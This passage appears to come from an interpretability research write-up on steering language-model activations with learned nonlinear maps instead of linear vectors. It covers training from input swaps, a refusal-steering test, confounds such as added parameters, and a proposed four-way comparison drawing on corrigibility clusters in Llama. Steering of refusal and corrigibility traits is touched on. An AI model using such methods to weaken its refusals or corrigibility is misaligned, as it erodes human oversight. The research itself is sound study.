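where $e_i$ is the axis of the $i$-th new coordinate and $\alpha_i$ is the amount added to it. If $f$ is a rotation, this is a steering vector. If one of the new coordinates is the angle on the weekday ring, adding 51.4 degrees to it advances any day by one.

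A neural network learns the nonlinear map $f$ from swaps between pairs of inputs, much as distributed alignment search learns a rotation. When no particular token reveals a trait, the training objective can instead use later activations that correlate with it. In a test on refusals, $f$ had a much larger effect than a linear map trained with the same objective.

Kim's linear control, which Curveball lacks, shows that the training objective alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain could still come from added parameters rather than curvature, because the nonlinear network is also far more flexible, and flexible maps succeeded even on random networks. Testing the map on kinds of prompt absent from its training would be a further check.

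Researchers could test whether curvature itself matters by comparing four methods on the same trait, model and layer: an ordinary vector, a vector whose strength depends on the input, separate vectors for different clusters of inputs, and a curved map. They would tune each method with equal effort and compare settings that leave the text equally coherent. Separate vectors are a particularly useful control because, when Raval and colleagues clustered Llama's activations for corrigibility, the best straight direction differed from cluster to cluster. Several straight vectors might therefore be enough, and only a further gain from the curved map would suggest that the path between the clusters matters.
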